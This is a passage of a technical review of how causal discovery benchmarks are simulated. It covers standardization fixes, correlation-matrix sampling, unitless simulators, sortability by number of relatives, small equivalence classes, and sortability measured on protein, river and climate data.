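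Later papers differ on whether this repair also divides the noise. Ormaniec and colleagues describe it as leaving the noise unchanged. With the noise unchanged, each weight of 1.5 in the running example's chain becomes 0.83, and the variances still rise, from 1 to 1.69 to 2.17. The repair also limits how strong an effect can be, because every rescaled weight is below 1. If a variable's only parent is a root, the correlation between the two cannot exceed 0.71.

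Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, describe a version that also divides the noise. (SCM stands for structural causal model.) This makes all three variances in the running example exactly 1. But in their simulations of random graphs, variances and R² values decreased on average along the causal order.

Chandler Squires and co-workers took a different approach in 2022. They estimated how much variance each variable's parents contributed, rescaled the weights to make this contribution 0.5, and added noise with variance 0.5. Every variable then has variance 1, so algorithms have no variance order to exploit. But causes explain exactly half the variance of every variable except the roots, so the simulator cannot produce weak or strong mechanisms.

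The repair also creates a new pattern. Herman and colleagues found that it makes R² fall along the causal order about as strongly as the usual recipe makes it rise. A variable without effects has an R² of exactly 0.5, while an earlier variable can have a higher R² because its effects help to predict it. The four-variable model from 2023 in which R² almost reversed the causal order has the same half-and-half split of variance.

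### Standardizing during generation

Ormaniec and colleagues changed one line of the usual simulator. Their internally standardized model works through the variables in causal order:

1. Compute a variable as the weighted sum of its parents plus noise, as usual.
2. Standardize the result to mean zero and variance one.
3. Use only this standardized version as the observed variable and as an input to its effects.

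In the running example, X₂ still has a variance of 3.25 before rescaling. The simulator then rescales X₂ to a variance of 1 before computing X₃, so X₃ also has a variance of 3.25 before rescaling, instead of 8.31. Noise makes up the same share of the variance in both variables, and each neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.83.

| Running example | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², usual recipe | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
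| R², internal standardization | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

With internal standardization, R² rises from X₁ to X₂, falls from X₂ to X₃, and is the same for X₁ and X₃. R²-sortability is therefore exactly 1/2, compared with 2/3 under the usual method.

The same symmetry holds in any forest. If every noise variance is 1 and S is the sum of the squared weights on all arrows into and out of a variable, its R² is

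R² = S / (1 + S).

This formula does not depend on the direction of the arrows, so X₂ would keep the same R² if either arrow pointed the other way.

In denser graphs, a variable's parents can be correlated, which adds a term to its variance before rescaling. This term averages zero if positive and negative weights are equally likely, but a negative term lowers R² more than an equally large positive term raises it. Variables with correlated parents tend to come late in the causal order, so R² should fall slightly along the order in dense graphs.

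Ormaniec and colleagues support this in simulations of 100 models for each setting, with 20 to 220 variables and three ranges of weights. R²-sortability stayed close to 0.5 under internal standardization, while ordinary standardized data were strongly sortable. They describe denser graphs as still close to unsortable, but Herman and colleagues, who generated 5,000 models of 20 variables for each density, found a mild but noticeable reverse pattern that grew with density. Ormaniec and colleagues' results for scale-free graphs are also limited because they oriented these graphs at random, instead of from late nodes to early ones, so that the number of incoming arrows would not reveal the order.

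Internal standardization also prevents long chains from becoming almost deterministic. Suppose that no variable has more than m parents, no weight exceeds w in absolute value, and every noise variance is σ². Each parent has variance 1, so together the parents contribute at most m²w² to a variable's variance before rescaling. The fraction of variance that causes explain is therefore at most

1 − σ² / (m²w² + σ²).

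In the running example this limit is 0.69, and both X₂ and X₃ reach it. The limit does not depend on the length of the chain, but it is weaker for variables with many parents. With four parents and weights of up to 2, it is 0.985, so the theorem still allows nearly deterministic relationships.

For standardized data from a forest, knowing a lower limit on the weights was enough to recover almost every arrow direction. Another theorem shows that under internal standardization with Gaussian noise of equal variance, knowing the weights does not help distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class. Every graph in the class can produce exactly the same distribution with the same weights on the same edges and the same noise variances.

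The proof uses a rule that Sewall Wright published in 1934. When all variables have variance 1, the correlation between two variables is the sum of the products of the standardized weights along each path between them that has no collider. A forest has at most one path between any two variables. If a variable has a single parent, the standardized weight is w/√(w² + σ²), which is the same in either direction. If it has several parents, it is a collider, and it has the same parents in every graph in the class. All the correlations therefore match. In the running example, the chain, its reverse and the fork all have neighbouring correlations of 0.83 when both weights are 1.5. After ordinary standardization, the reversed chain and the fork needed different weights to reproduce the data.

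The theorem does not extend to graphs with loops, and Ormaniec and colleagues give a counterexample with three variables. In a triangle with all weights and noise variances equal to 1, the first two variables in the causal order have a correlation of 0.71, and the last has a correlation of 0.81 with each of them. Someone who knew that the weights were equal could therefore tell which variable came last.

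The paper argues tentatively that limiting the scale of each variable may not be completely unrealistic, because a physical mechanism cannot put out more energy than it receives. It also acknowledges that making the graph harder to identify can be an advantage or a drawback, depending on which assumptions a researcher can check in practice.

Herman and colleagues object that the method still limits how strong effects can be relative to noise. When the noise variance is 1, the usual weights are between 0.5 and 2 times the noise standard deviation, so a single cause explains between 20 and 80 percent of an effect's variance. This limit comes from the range of weights, which a user can widen, rather than from standardization itself. Herman and colleagues also point out that the method standardizes a finite sample, so the underlying variances are not exactly 1. This is true of the sampling procedure,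 but Ormaniec and colleagues also give an algorithm that calculates the exact scaling for linear models.

### How the scores change

Ormaniec and colleagues then compared causal discovery methods on raw, standardized and internally standardized data. They used Erdős–Rényi graphs with 20 or 100 variables, an average of two neighbours per variable, and weights between 0.5 and 2. Each comparison used 20 models, with 1,000 samples per model.

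The table gives median F1 scores for the linear graphs with 100 variables. These scores may be slightly too high because they come from the tuning runs, in which the researchers chose each method's settings using separate models from the same distributions.

| Method | Raw | Standardized | Internally standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOLEM-EV | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| NOTEARS | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
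| PC | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| GOLEM-NV | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

PC ranked third of these four on raw data but first on both kinds of standardized data. Its lead over NOTEARS was much smaller with internal standardization. On graphs with 20 variables, GOLEM-NV scored higher than NOTEARS on ordinary standardized data (0.38 to 0.30) but lower on internally standardized data (0.45 to 0.50).

Neither kind of standardized data has a variance order, so variance order cannot explain why NOTEARS does better on one than on the other. Noise scales are a more likely explanation, because when Ormaniec and colleagues isolated them, those from internal standardization reduced its performance less. With weights between 0.3 and 0.8, where variance accumulates less, the advantage on internally standardized data almost disappeared (0.84 against 0.83 with 100 variables).

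PC does not depend on units, so its improvement must come from the different correlations. The near-deterministic relationships in the usual simulations make conditional independence tests unreliable. GES also did better with internal standardization, particularly on large graphs. The usual simulations therefore favoured methods that use the variance order and also made the task harder for some competing methods.

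As expected, the baseline that sorts by variance did best on raw data, and the one that sorts by R² did better on raw and ordinary standardized data than on internally standardized data.

AVICI is a neural network that Lars Lorch and co-workers trained on simulated data sets to predict the probability of each possible arrow. Ormaniec and colleagues tested the published versions, whose training data came from ordinary standardized models. Like sorting by R², AVICI performed about equally well on the two kinds of standardized data when the weights were between 0.3 and 0.8, and significantly better on the ordinary kind when the weights were larger. Ormaniec and colleagues suggest that AVICI may be exploiting the correlation pattern in its training data.

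AVICI appears to have learned the artifact, but the experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that its accuracy dropped because the data were unfamiliar. Trained networks often do worse on data that differ from their training data in any respect. Small weights make internally standardized data more like AVICI's training data, so they would shrink the gap under either explanation. Retraining AVICI on internally standardized data would help to separate the two explanations. If the retrained version recovered the lost accuracy on such data, the drop would mostly reflect unfamiliar data rather than the loss of a helpful pattern.

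The differences were generally smaller with nonlinear effects. In the tuning runs with 100 variables, NOTEARS scored 0.50 on raw data, 0.43 after ordinary standardization and 0.61 with internal standardization, so it did best on data without a variance order.

### Sampling correlation matrices

Simulations usually draw weights and noise variances, which determine the correlations. Bryan Andrews and Erich Kummerfeld reversed this order in *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery*, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Their method first draws a correlation matrix that fits the graph, then derives the weights and noise variances from that matrix, so all variables have variance 1 from the start.

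It adapts the Onion method, which Soumyadip Ghosh and Shane Henderson developed in 2003 to sample correlation matrices uniformly. The Onion method builds the matrix one layer at a time, adding a row and a column for each new variable. The adaptation also keeps track of the graph:

1. Put the roots first, with no correlation between them.
2. For the next variable in causal order, with k parents, draw a random point inside a k-dimensional ball of radius 1. The squared distance from the centre is the share of variance that the parents explain, and the rest is noise.
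3. Convert the point into weights for the k parents, taking the correlations between them into account. Every other earlier variable gets a weight of zero.
4. Calculate the new variable's correlations with all the earlier ones, add them to the matrix, and repeat.

Andrews and Kummerfeld present a theorem that their simulation method samples uniformly from all correlation matrices that fit the graph. They argue that this is fair because it covers every possible matrix and leaves researchers no settings to adjust in favour of their own methods. Researchers still choose the graph.

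The distribution of the random point depends on how many variables are still to come. If that number is r, the preprint's formula implies that the k parents explain an average share of

k / (k + r + 2).

In a graph with 100 variables, five parents explain an average of 9 percent of the 51st variable's variance but 71 percent of the last variable's. When every pair of variables is joined by an arrow, this adjustment makes the sampling uniform.

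The claim of uniformity is harder to accept for sparser graphs. In a three-variable chain, X₁ explains an average of 1/4 of the variance of X₂, and X₂ explains 1/3 of the variance of X₃. In the reversed chain, the stronger relationship is between X₂ and X₁. Both chains fit the same set of correlation matrices, so a method that samples those matrices differently for each chain cannot be uniform over the set in both cases.

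Data simulated with their method retain a weak R² pattern. For Erdős–Rényi graphs with 20 variables and an average of ten neighbours, the absolute rank correlation between R² and causal order was 0.86 under the usual method, 0.50 under an alternative with weights between −1 and 1, and 0.26 under theirs. They suggest that some property of the graphs themselves may produce the remaining pattern. The rising share of explained variance in their method is another possible source.

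The comparison also showed that the usual weights lose their gap around zero after standardization. On graphs with 100 variables, the usual threshold of 0.3 would delete more than half of the true edges in the standardized versions of all three simulations. Some standardized weights under the usual recipe were about 10 in absolute value, which is possible only when the effects of nearly identical parents almost cancel.

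Andrews and Kummerfeld lowered the threshold of DAGMA, a continuous structure learner, to 0.1, but it still did not perform well on their data. They attribute this partly to weak standardized effects and partly to the lack of a variance order. PC and greedy search did poorly on the usual data, as they did in the comparison by Ormaniec and colleagues. Andrews and Kummerfeld also attribute this to near-deterministic relationships.

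They acknowledge that their data do not resemble brain imaging, climate, genomic or health-record data, and that a researcher studying a particular system may learn more from a simulation built for it. The method also leaves out feedback loops, hidden common causes and time series.

Herman and colleagues report a more surprising flaw, that the method produces variances that fall strongly along the causal order. The method is designed to give every variable a variance of exactly 1, so the pattern probably comes from how they implemented it or generated data from its output. They link the particularly low scores for NOTEARS on these data to the falling variances, so those scores are weak evidence about the simulation method itself.

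### Drawing the split between parents and noise

Herman and colleagues first asked which patterns a simulator should produce. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ where all weights and noise variances are 1, the variables have variances of 1, 2 and 3. A researcher who leaves X₁ out of the model still measures variances of 2 and 3 for X₂ and X₃, but the usual recipe would give a two-variable chain variances of 1 and 2. The recipe therefore makes a variable's variance depend on how many of its ancestors the researcher included, which is a modelling choice rather than a property of the system.

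They also consider a variable with a variance of 4, where two unrelated parents explain 75 percent of that variance. If an intervention makes the parents negatively correlated, the variance can fall to 2.59 and the explained share to 61 percent, even though the mechanism that produces the variable has not changed. So a simulator should not let distant parts of the graph influence the relative sizes of a variable's weights and noise.

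These arguments lead to three criteria for a simulator.

- It is unitless if every variable has mean zero and variance one.
- It is Markov-consistent if the distribution of a variable's weights and noise depends only on its number of parents, apart from a common scaling factor.
- It is unrestricted if the variance due to a single parent, divided by the variance due to noise, can take any positive value.

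Their method meets all three. For each variable with k parents, it proceeds as follows.

1. Draw k independent values from a standard normal distribution and rescale them to a vector of length 1. This sets the relative sizes and signs of the weights.
2. Draw a number between 0 and 1 uniformly and take its k-th root, r.
3. Multiply the vector by r to get provisional weights, and set the provisional noise variance to 1 − r².
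4. Calculate the variance that results from the parents' actual correlations, and rescale the weights and noise to make it 1.

If the parents are uncorrelated, they explain a share r² of the variance, and r² averages k/(k + 2). The Onion adaptation uses the same distribution for the last variable in a graph but gives earlier variables more noise. The table compares the share of each variable's variance that its cause explains in a three-variable chain. The last two rows are averages over random draws.

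| Simulator | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe, weights of 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Half-and-half repair | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Internal standardization, weights of 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Onion adaptation | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Unitless, unrestricted, Markov-consistent | 0.33 | 0.33 |

On random graphs with 20 variables, this method produced a wide range of R²-sortability values, averaging slightly below 0.5 at every density, so R² tends to fall slightly along the causal order. Herman and colleagues argue that real systems should do the same. The R² of a common effect cannot exceed the share of its variance that its causes explain, because the causes carry no information about its noise. A common cause with many effects can have an R² close to 1, because each effect is a separate noisy measurement of it. With two neighbours, the average R² under their method is only slightly lower for a common effect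 (0.50) than for a common cause (0.53).

The argument depends on how quickly the noise share shrinks as a variable gains parents. In a forest with internal standardization, this share shrinks just fast enough that a common cause and a common effect with the same weights have the same R². A reverse pattern is therefore not inevitable, and whether real systems have one is an empirical question. The time-series version of their own method tends to produce the opposite pattern, with data that are slightly R²-sortable on average.

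Herman and colleagues also tested how the simulator affects the scores. On data from the usual recipe, NOTEARS did best, followed closely by BOSS, a method that searches over causal orders. Both did much worse with every alternative simulator, although BOSS still had the highest scores on data without a variance order. Compared with internal standardization, the new simulation method slightly raised the scores of PC, slightly lowered those of NOTEARS and clearly lowered those of BOSS.

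The two simulators have similar sortability, so the drop in BOSS's performance suggests that the range of effect strengths also matters. An unrestricted simulator sometimes draws effects too weak for any method to detect in a finite sample. Part of the drop may therefore come from a harder task rather than from the loss of a pattern that BOSS had used.

In all three new methods, the user chooses the graph. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* has since compared them using three sorting criteria, one of which depends only on the graph.

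## The shape of random graphs also reveals the order, 2026

In May 2026 Alexander Reisach, Gilles Blanchard, Antoine Chambaz and Sebastian Weichwald showed that the usual random graphs have a pattern that doesn't depend on the weights and noise a simulator adds. Their paper, *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, introduces a count called the number of relatives. Sorting variables by this count often produces an order close to a causal one.

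### Counting relatives

A variable's relatives are all the variables that share an ancestor with it. Each variable counts as its own ancestor and descendant, so it is also its own relative.

An effect has at least as many relatives as each of its causes. If X is an ancestor of Y, every ancestor of X is also an ancestor of Y. The descendants of X's ancestors are therefore also descendants of Y's ancestors, so every relative of X is a relative of Y.

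In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, all three variables descend from X₁, so each has three relatives. Sorting by number of relatives produces a three-way tie and does no better than chance. In the collider A → B ← C, B has three relatives, while A and C have two each (themselves and B). Sorting puts B last, which gives a causal order.

The two graphs differ in their number of roots. An effect has more relatives than its cause exactly when it descends from a root that the cause does not. For example, B descends from C, but A does not. In a graph with one root, every variable has the same relatives, so the count contains no information about the order.

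Sortability by relatives is the share of arrows along which the number of relatives rises, with ties counting as one half. Varsortability counts paths instead of arrows. Sortability by relatives is 1/2 for the chain and 1 for the collider, and it cannot be lower than 1/2. In a graph with 60 arrows and a value of 0.9, sorting by relatives and breaking ties at random would reverse about six arrows.

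### Why density matters

For Erdős–Rényi graphs, Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues prove a lower bound on the pattern. Consider a large graph with about c edges per variable, oriented along a fixed order. Suppose that it has an arrow from X to Y, where X is a fraction q_X of the way through the order and Y a fraction q_Y. As the graph grows, the expected sortability of this arrow is at least

1/2 + 1/2 · [1 − exp(e^(−2c·q_Y) − e^(−2c·q_X))].

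The bound covers only one way for Y to gain relatives. If a root lies between X and Y in the order and is a parent of Y, then Y descends from it but X does not, because X comes before the root. The expected number of such roots approaches e^(−2c·q_X) − e^(−2c·q_Y), and the expression in square brackets is a lower limit on the probability that at least one exists.

The formula gives these values for a cause one fifth of the way through the order and an effect four fifths of the way through.

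| Edges per variable (c) | Lower bound on sortability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.51 |

In very sparse graphs, Y rarely has a second parent that could be a new root. In very dense graphs there are few roots, and most variables descend from all of them.

The pattern is stronger than the bound because Y can also inherit new roots through its other parents. In simulations with up to 100 variables, sortability by relatives was high between about one and five edges per variable, and the upper end of this range grew slowly with graph size. The range was wider for scale-free graphs, but the paper has no corresponding theorem for them.

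Many published benchmarks use these densities. The paper lists settings from 26 studies published between 1995 and 2025. Their Erdős–Rényi graphs all have between 0.75 and 4 edges per variable, and only one study uses fewer than 1. The list is not a systematic sample. The pattern is also weaker in some of the smaller graphs. For example, a graph with ten variables and four edges per variable has about 40 of the 45 possible arrows, so it is nearly complete, and a complete graph has a single root and a sortability of exactly 1/2.

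### Estimating relatives from correlations

In a linear Gaussian model, two variables that share no ancestor are uncorrelated, and under faithfulness, two that share one are correlated. A researcher can therefore estimate how many relatives a variable has by counting how many of its correlations with other variables exceed a threshold.

Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues set the threshold at the smallest correlation significant at the 5 percent level, which is about 0.06 with 1,000 observations. Their baseline works like the ones for variance and R², but sorts the variables by increasing count.

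The estimate can be wrong in either direction. About one in 20 unrelated pairs will exceed the threshold by chance, while distant relatives may fall below it. If neighbours in a chain have a correlation of 0.5, variables five arrows apart have a correlation of 0.03 and will usually appear unrelated.

### Four simulators and three ways to sort

To compare the newer simulators, the researchers drew graphs with 30 variables and one to ten edges per variable. They used ten graphs for each combination of graph type and density, and 1,000 observations per graph. They generated the data using ordinary standardization, internal standardization, the Onion adaptation, and the unitless method of Herman and colleagues.

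| Simulator | Variance | R² | Estimated number of relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standardization | Chance level | High in denser Erdős–Rényi and sparser scale-free graphs | Close to the true pattern |
| Internal standardization | Chance level | High in many settings, especially scale-free graphs | Close to the true pattern |
| Onion adaptation | Chance level | Higher in scale-free than in Erdős–Rényi graphs | Pattern too weak in sparse graphs, slightly too strong in dense ones |
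| Unitless method | Chance level | Higher in scale-free than in Erdős–Rényi graphs, but less so | Same errors as for the Onion adaptation |

All four simulators are designed to equalize the variances, but the true number of relatives depends only on the graph, so changing the weights or noise cannot remove the pattern in that number. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, this pattern tended to be strongest where the R² pattern was weak. In scale-free graphs with one to four edges per variable, both patterns were strong under all four simulators.

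The estimates missed part of the pattern in sparse graphs, perhaps because the Onion adaptation and the unitless method sometimes draw weak effects. In dense graphs, the estimated counts followed the causal order slightly better than the true counts did, so the estimates must also reflect something other than the graph, possibly the strength of the correlations.

The R² results for internal standardization seem to conflict with two earlier studies. Ormaniec and colleagues found R²-sortability close to 0.5, and Herman and colleagues found a slight reverse pattern in dense graphs. The signs of the weights may explain the difference. Both earlier studies drew positive and negative weights equally often, whereas the 2026 paper reports only positive weights, between 0.5 and 1.

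A three-variable graph shows how much the signs of the weights can matter. Let X₁ cause X₂, and let both cause X₃, with all weights and noise variances equal to 1. Under internal standardization, R² is 0.67 for X₁ and X₂ and 0.77 for X₃. If the weight from X₂ to X₃ is −1 instead, the two parents' contributions partly cancel and the R² of X₃ drops to 0.37, while the other two values stay the same. X₃, the last variable in the causal order, therefore has the highest R² when all weights are positive but the lowest when R² is averaged over both signs.

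### Sorting by relatives against other methods

Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues compared their baseline with R² sorting, the continuous structure learner DAGMA, and FLOP. *Embracing Discrete Search* (Wienöbst, Henckel and Weichwald, 2025) introduced FLOP as a fast search over causal orders.

1. For a given order, FLOP chooses each variable's parents from the variables before it, adding or removing candidates when this improves the Bayesian information criterion.
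2. It takes each variable in turn and moves it to the position that gives the best total score, repeating this until no move helps.
3. It swaps a few random pairs in the best order found so far and searches again, as often as the user's budget allows.

Like PC and GES, FLOP returns only an equivalence class. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with 50 variables and about 200 edges, FLOP with 20 restarts found exactly the right class in 60 percent of cases, while PC, GES and DAGMA never did. Wienöbst and colleagues also found that FLOP's graphs had a lower DAGMA loss than the graphs DAGMA returned, so DAGMA's optimizer was missing better solutions.

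The 2026 comparison used the same kinds of simulated data as the sortability tests, plus raw data. It scored the graphs by SHD and by a measure similar to SID that also counts an effect as an error if an equivalence class leaves it undetermined.

FLOP did best in all but the densest Erdős–Rényi graphs. With one or two edges per variable, sorting by relatives came close to FLOP on raw, standardized and internally standardized data. In moderately sparse graphs, sorting by relatives matched or beat R² sorting under the three simulators designed to remove earlier patterns. On scale-free graphs, R² sorting did better than sorting by relatives on ordinary standardized data, but sorting by relatives came second to FLOP under the three newer simulators at the usual densities. DAGMA was competitive only on raw data.

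As with sorting by R², the baseline's good scores do not show that other methods use the pattern. The researchers did not tune any of the algorithms and tested only linear models.

### Small equivalence classes

FLOP came surprisingly close to the true graph, given that the noise was Gaussian with unequal variances. So the researchers computed the classes of 100 random graphs with 30 variables at each density.

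| Edges per variable | Average class size, Erdős–Rényi | Undirected edges | Average class size, scale-free | Undirected edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154.4 | 27.8% | 36.3 | 15.5% |
| 2 | 28.2 | 9.3% | 65.0 | 10.5% |
| 4 | 11.8 | 3.3% | 21.8 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 24.9 | 1.8% | 5.3 | 1.3% |

Even a class of 28 graphs leaves few edge directions undetermined. In Erdős–Rényi graphs with two edges per variable, only five or six of about 60 edges had no determined direction.

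A theorem shows that if the number of relatives rises along every arrow, the graph is the only one in its class. In the proof, the arrows into each variable are determined in order from causes to effects.

Y must have at least two parents that are not connected to each other. If all of Y's parents were connected to one another, the last of them in the causal order would descend from all the others. It would then descend from the same roots as Y and have the same number of relatives, which contradicts the assumption. The two unconnected parents form a collider at Y, and colliders reveal the directions of their arrows.

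Any parent C of Y that is not part of such a collider must be connected to all of Y's other parents. By a similar argument, C must have an arrow to some parent D that is part of a collider. Since C → D and D → Y are already known, the edge between C and Y must point to Y to avoid a cycle.

The converse is false, as the graph A → C ← B with an additional arrow C → D shows. Its class has only one member, but its sortability is 0.83 because C and D both have four relatives. The theorem also does not establish how large a class can be when sortability is high but below 1. Since FLOP never counts relatives, the small classes explain its success more directly than the sorting pattern does. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues caution that unknown patterns in the data may also have helped FLOP.

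*Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) used a computer to count the equivalence classes of all DAGs with up to ten variables. The ratio of classes to DAGs approached about 0.267, which is an average of fewer than four DAGs per class. *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (Schmid and Sly, 2022) proved that the expected class size stays bounded as the number of variables grows, if every DAG is equally likely. But most DAGs are dense, with about half of all possible edges, so this result does not apply to sparse benchmarks.

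In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) proved that for sparse graphs, the expected class size grows exponentially with the number of variables when the average number of edges per variable stays fixed and is large enough. They sampled graphs differently, drawing arrows in both directions and rejecting any graph with a cycle. Their proof relies on arrows from a root to a variable with no other parent. Reversing such an arrow gives another graph in the same class, so k such arrows with no variables in common give at least 2ᵏ graphs in the class.

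Graphs oriented along an order also contain these arrows. With two edges per variable, the expected number is about four in an Erdős–Rényi graph with 30 variables and about 120 in one with 1,000. The class is therefore enormous in large graphs, but these arrows are still only about 6 percent of all edges. This share matters more for benchmark scores than the class size does, because a method that finds the right class can only get the direction of the undirected edges wrong.

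### When FLOP beats DirectLiNGAM

In November 2026, Kugler and colleagues tested whether small classes could let FLOP beat a method designed to find the whole graph. They compared it with DirectLiNGAM on linear data with non-Gaussian noise, which satisfy DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. Each setting had 50 graphs, each with 50 variables and 1,000 samples. The researchers turned FLOP's output into a single DAG by randomly directing its undirected edges while staying within the class.

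On Erdős–Rényi graphs with an average degree of four, FLOP had a lower SHD than DirectLiNGAM. FLOP's few randomly chosen edge directions caused fewer errors than DirectLiNGAM made when estimating the graph from a finite sample.

The ranking reversed on chains without colliders, where DirectLiNGAM did better than FLOP. The equivalence class of such a chain contains 50 graphs, one for each possible root, so none of the 49 edges has a determined direction. FLOP still found which variables were neighbours but had to choose the root arbitrarily. A uniformly random choice would reverse about 17 arrows on average. Since the noise and weights followed the same distributions in both tests, changing the graph was enough to change the ranking.

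The results also depended on graph density, the noise distribution and the error measure. FLOP became much less accurate as the graphs became denser, while DirectLiNGAM stayed fairly stable. More searching did not help, because in the densest graphs FLOP found wrong graphs that scored at least as well as the true one. DirectLiNGAM failed when the noise was close to Gaussian, but FLOP was unaffected. In one set of graphs with uniform noise, FLOP had the better SHD, but DirectLiNGAM made fewer errors on a measure of intervention effects that emphasizes the causal order.

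### Graphs unrolled in time

Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues propose a different way to generate graphs, based on time series. It starts with a summary graph in which every variable has an arrow to itself and other cycles are allowed. The simulator makes one copy of each variable for each of T time steps. For every arrow i → j in the summary graph, it draws an arrow from i at each step to j at the next. The resulting graph cannot contain a cycle because every arrow points forward in time.

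Sortability by relatives approaches 1/2 as T grows if every path in the summary graph from one variable to another is matched by a path back. After enough steps, every variable in a connected group then descends from all of that group's variables at the first step, so these variables have the same roots and therefore the same number of relatives. One way to build such a summary graph is to draw an Erdős–Rényi graph and replace each edge with two arrows in opposite directions.

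For example, if A and B influence each other and themselves, the number of relatives rises only between the first and second steps. With T steps, sortability is T/(2(T − 1)), or 0.63 for five steps and 0.51 for 50. Larger summary graphs need more time. The researchers simulated 100 summary graphs with ten variables each.

| Time steps | Variables in the unrolled graph | Average sortability by relatives |
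|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 250 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.53 |

Short series therefore keep much of the pattern, and long ones produce graphs larger than most benchmarks use. The method also does not set the weights or noise, so variance or R² could still reveal the order. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues leave it to further research to determine how to choose these parameters and whether such graphs are suitable for benchmarks at all.

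Unrolling also does not make the equivalence classes larger. Under the condition on the summary graph, every variable after the first step has at least two parents, unless it is isolated in the summary graph. Those parents belong to the same time step, so no arrow connects them, and their arrows into the variable form a collider. If no variables are isolated, every arrow is part of a collider, so the class contains only one graph. Sorting by relatives would then do little better than chance in a long series, but a method that finds the correct class would still recover every arrow.

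## Whether real data show these patterns and whether methods may use them

Patterns in simulated data would matter less if real data shared them. Researchers can rarely check this because measuring sortability requires the true causal graph. The available measurements differ widely between systems. In some river data, variances fall from cause to effect, so a method that relies on them rising would tend to point arrows the wrong way.

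### The protein data

Reisach and colleagues measured an average varsortability of 0.57 on the Sachs protein data in 2021, which is close to chance, and reported 0.65 in 2023. Both times, they used 853 observations and a reference network of 17 arrows. They resampled the observations with replacement and averaged over the resulting data sets, ten in 2021 and 30 in 2023.

The different samples probably do not explain the gap, because varsortability had a standard deviation of only 0.01 across the 2021 samples. The teams may have prepared the data differently or used reference networks with slightly different arrows. Both values are still far below the average of more than 0.94 in the usual simulations.

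R²-sortability was higher, at 0.82 on the original observations and 0.79 on average across the 2023 samples. Sorting by R² still gave only a small advantage over a random order.

| Method (2023 results) | Mean SID | Range | Mean SHD | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 43.7 | 37 to 49 | 11.4 | 9 to 16 |
| Sorting by variance | 45.1 | 43 to 47 | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Sorting by R² | 48.1 | 43 to 51 | 14.4 | 12 to 17 |
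| FGES | 48.4 | 45 to 55 | 12.8 | 11 to 15 |
| Random order | 52.6 | 42 to 59 | 16.2 | 14 to 19 |
| Empty graph | 53 | | 17 | |

PC did best on both measures, but the ranges overlap and no method did well. Sorting by variance had a better SID than sorting by R², although varsortability was lower than R²-sortability. Sortability is therefore a poor guide to which baseline will do better on a single graph with 11 variables. Results were also poor in the 2021 comparison, where most methods scored about as well as a random order or an empty graph, and the empty graph had a better SHD than most of them.

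GLIDE, a more recent method, did better. It looks for sets of parents that predict a variable in the same way across different subsamples. In *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship*, it had an average SHD of 8.7 on the Sachs data and returned no false arrows, so it must have found about eight of the 17 true arrows. This suggests that the data contain more usable information than the sorting baselines extract, though one small data set cannot show how well this carries over to others.

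### Time series, rivers and laboratory devices

*Sortability of Time Series Data* (Lohse and Wahl, 2024) extends the two measures to time series, where variables can influence each other over time. Pairs that do so have no causal order, so the extended measures count only pairs with a causal path in one direction and none in the other.

They first simulated data using a recipe from the paper that introduced DYNOTEARS. Average varsortability was 0.54 to 0.58 for graphs of 10 to 100 variables, with about 0.71 for arrows between variables at the same moment and 0.54 to 0.56 for arrows from the past. R²-sortability was close to 0.5 throughout. Time-series simulations can have a much weaker variance order than the usual simulations without time, although Ferdous and Gani found 0.93 for same-moment arrows in their benchmark.

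Lohse and Wahl then grouped simulated ten-variable data sets by varsortability. The F1 of DYNOTEARS rose with varsortability, and almost all of the improvement came from same-moment arrows. When varsortability was low, DYNOTEARS did better on standardized data. Variances that fall from cause to effect can thus hurt the method's performance, and standardizing helps by removing this misleading information.

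The data from the Causality 4 Climate competition are simulated or partly simulated, but some imitate real weather and climate records. Varsortability was 0.90 to 0.91 for the climate data, 0.77 to 0.84 for the weather data, 0.56 to 0.66 for simpler autoregressive models, and 0.21 for one set based on a logistic model. The high values support Weichwald and colleagues' explanation of why their entries, which ranked links by raw coefficients, won. R²-sortability for the climate data was only 0.19 to 0.30, so R² tended to fall along the causal order while variance rose.

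The river data are real measurements of extreme flow at stations along the Danube and three parts of the Colorado. The task is to recover the river network without knowing where the stations are. Lohse and Wahl compared the sorting baselines with the partial-correlation method PCMCI⁺. The last five columns show F1 scores.

| River | Varsortability | R²-sortability | Rising variance | Falling variance | Rising R² | Random order | PCMCI⁺ |
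|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Lower Colorado | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Middle Colorado | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Upper Colorado | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

On the Danube, variance falls from the upstream station to the downstream one in about 93 percent of pairs. Sorting stations by increasing variance did worse than a random order, and sorting by decreasing variance instead raised F1 from 0.08 to 0.20. That order was nearly correct, but the baseline still scored far below PCMCI⁺, so its regressions must have selected many wrong arrows.

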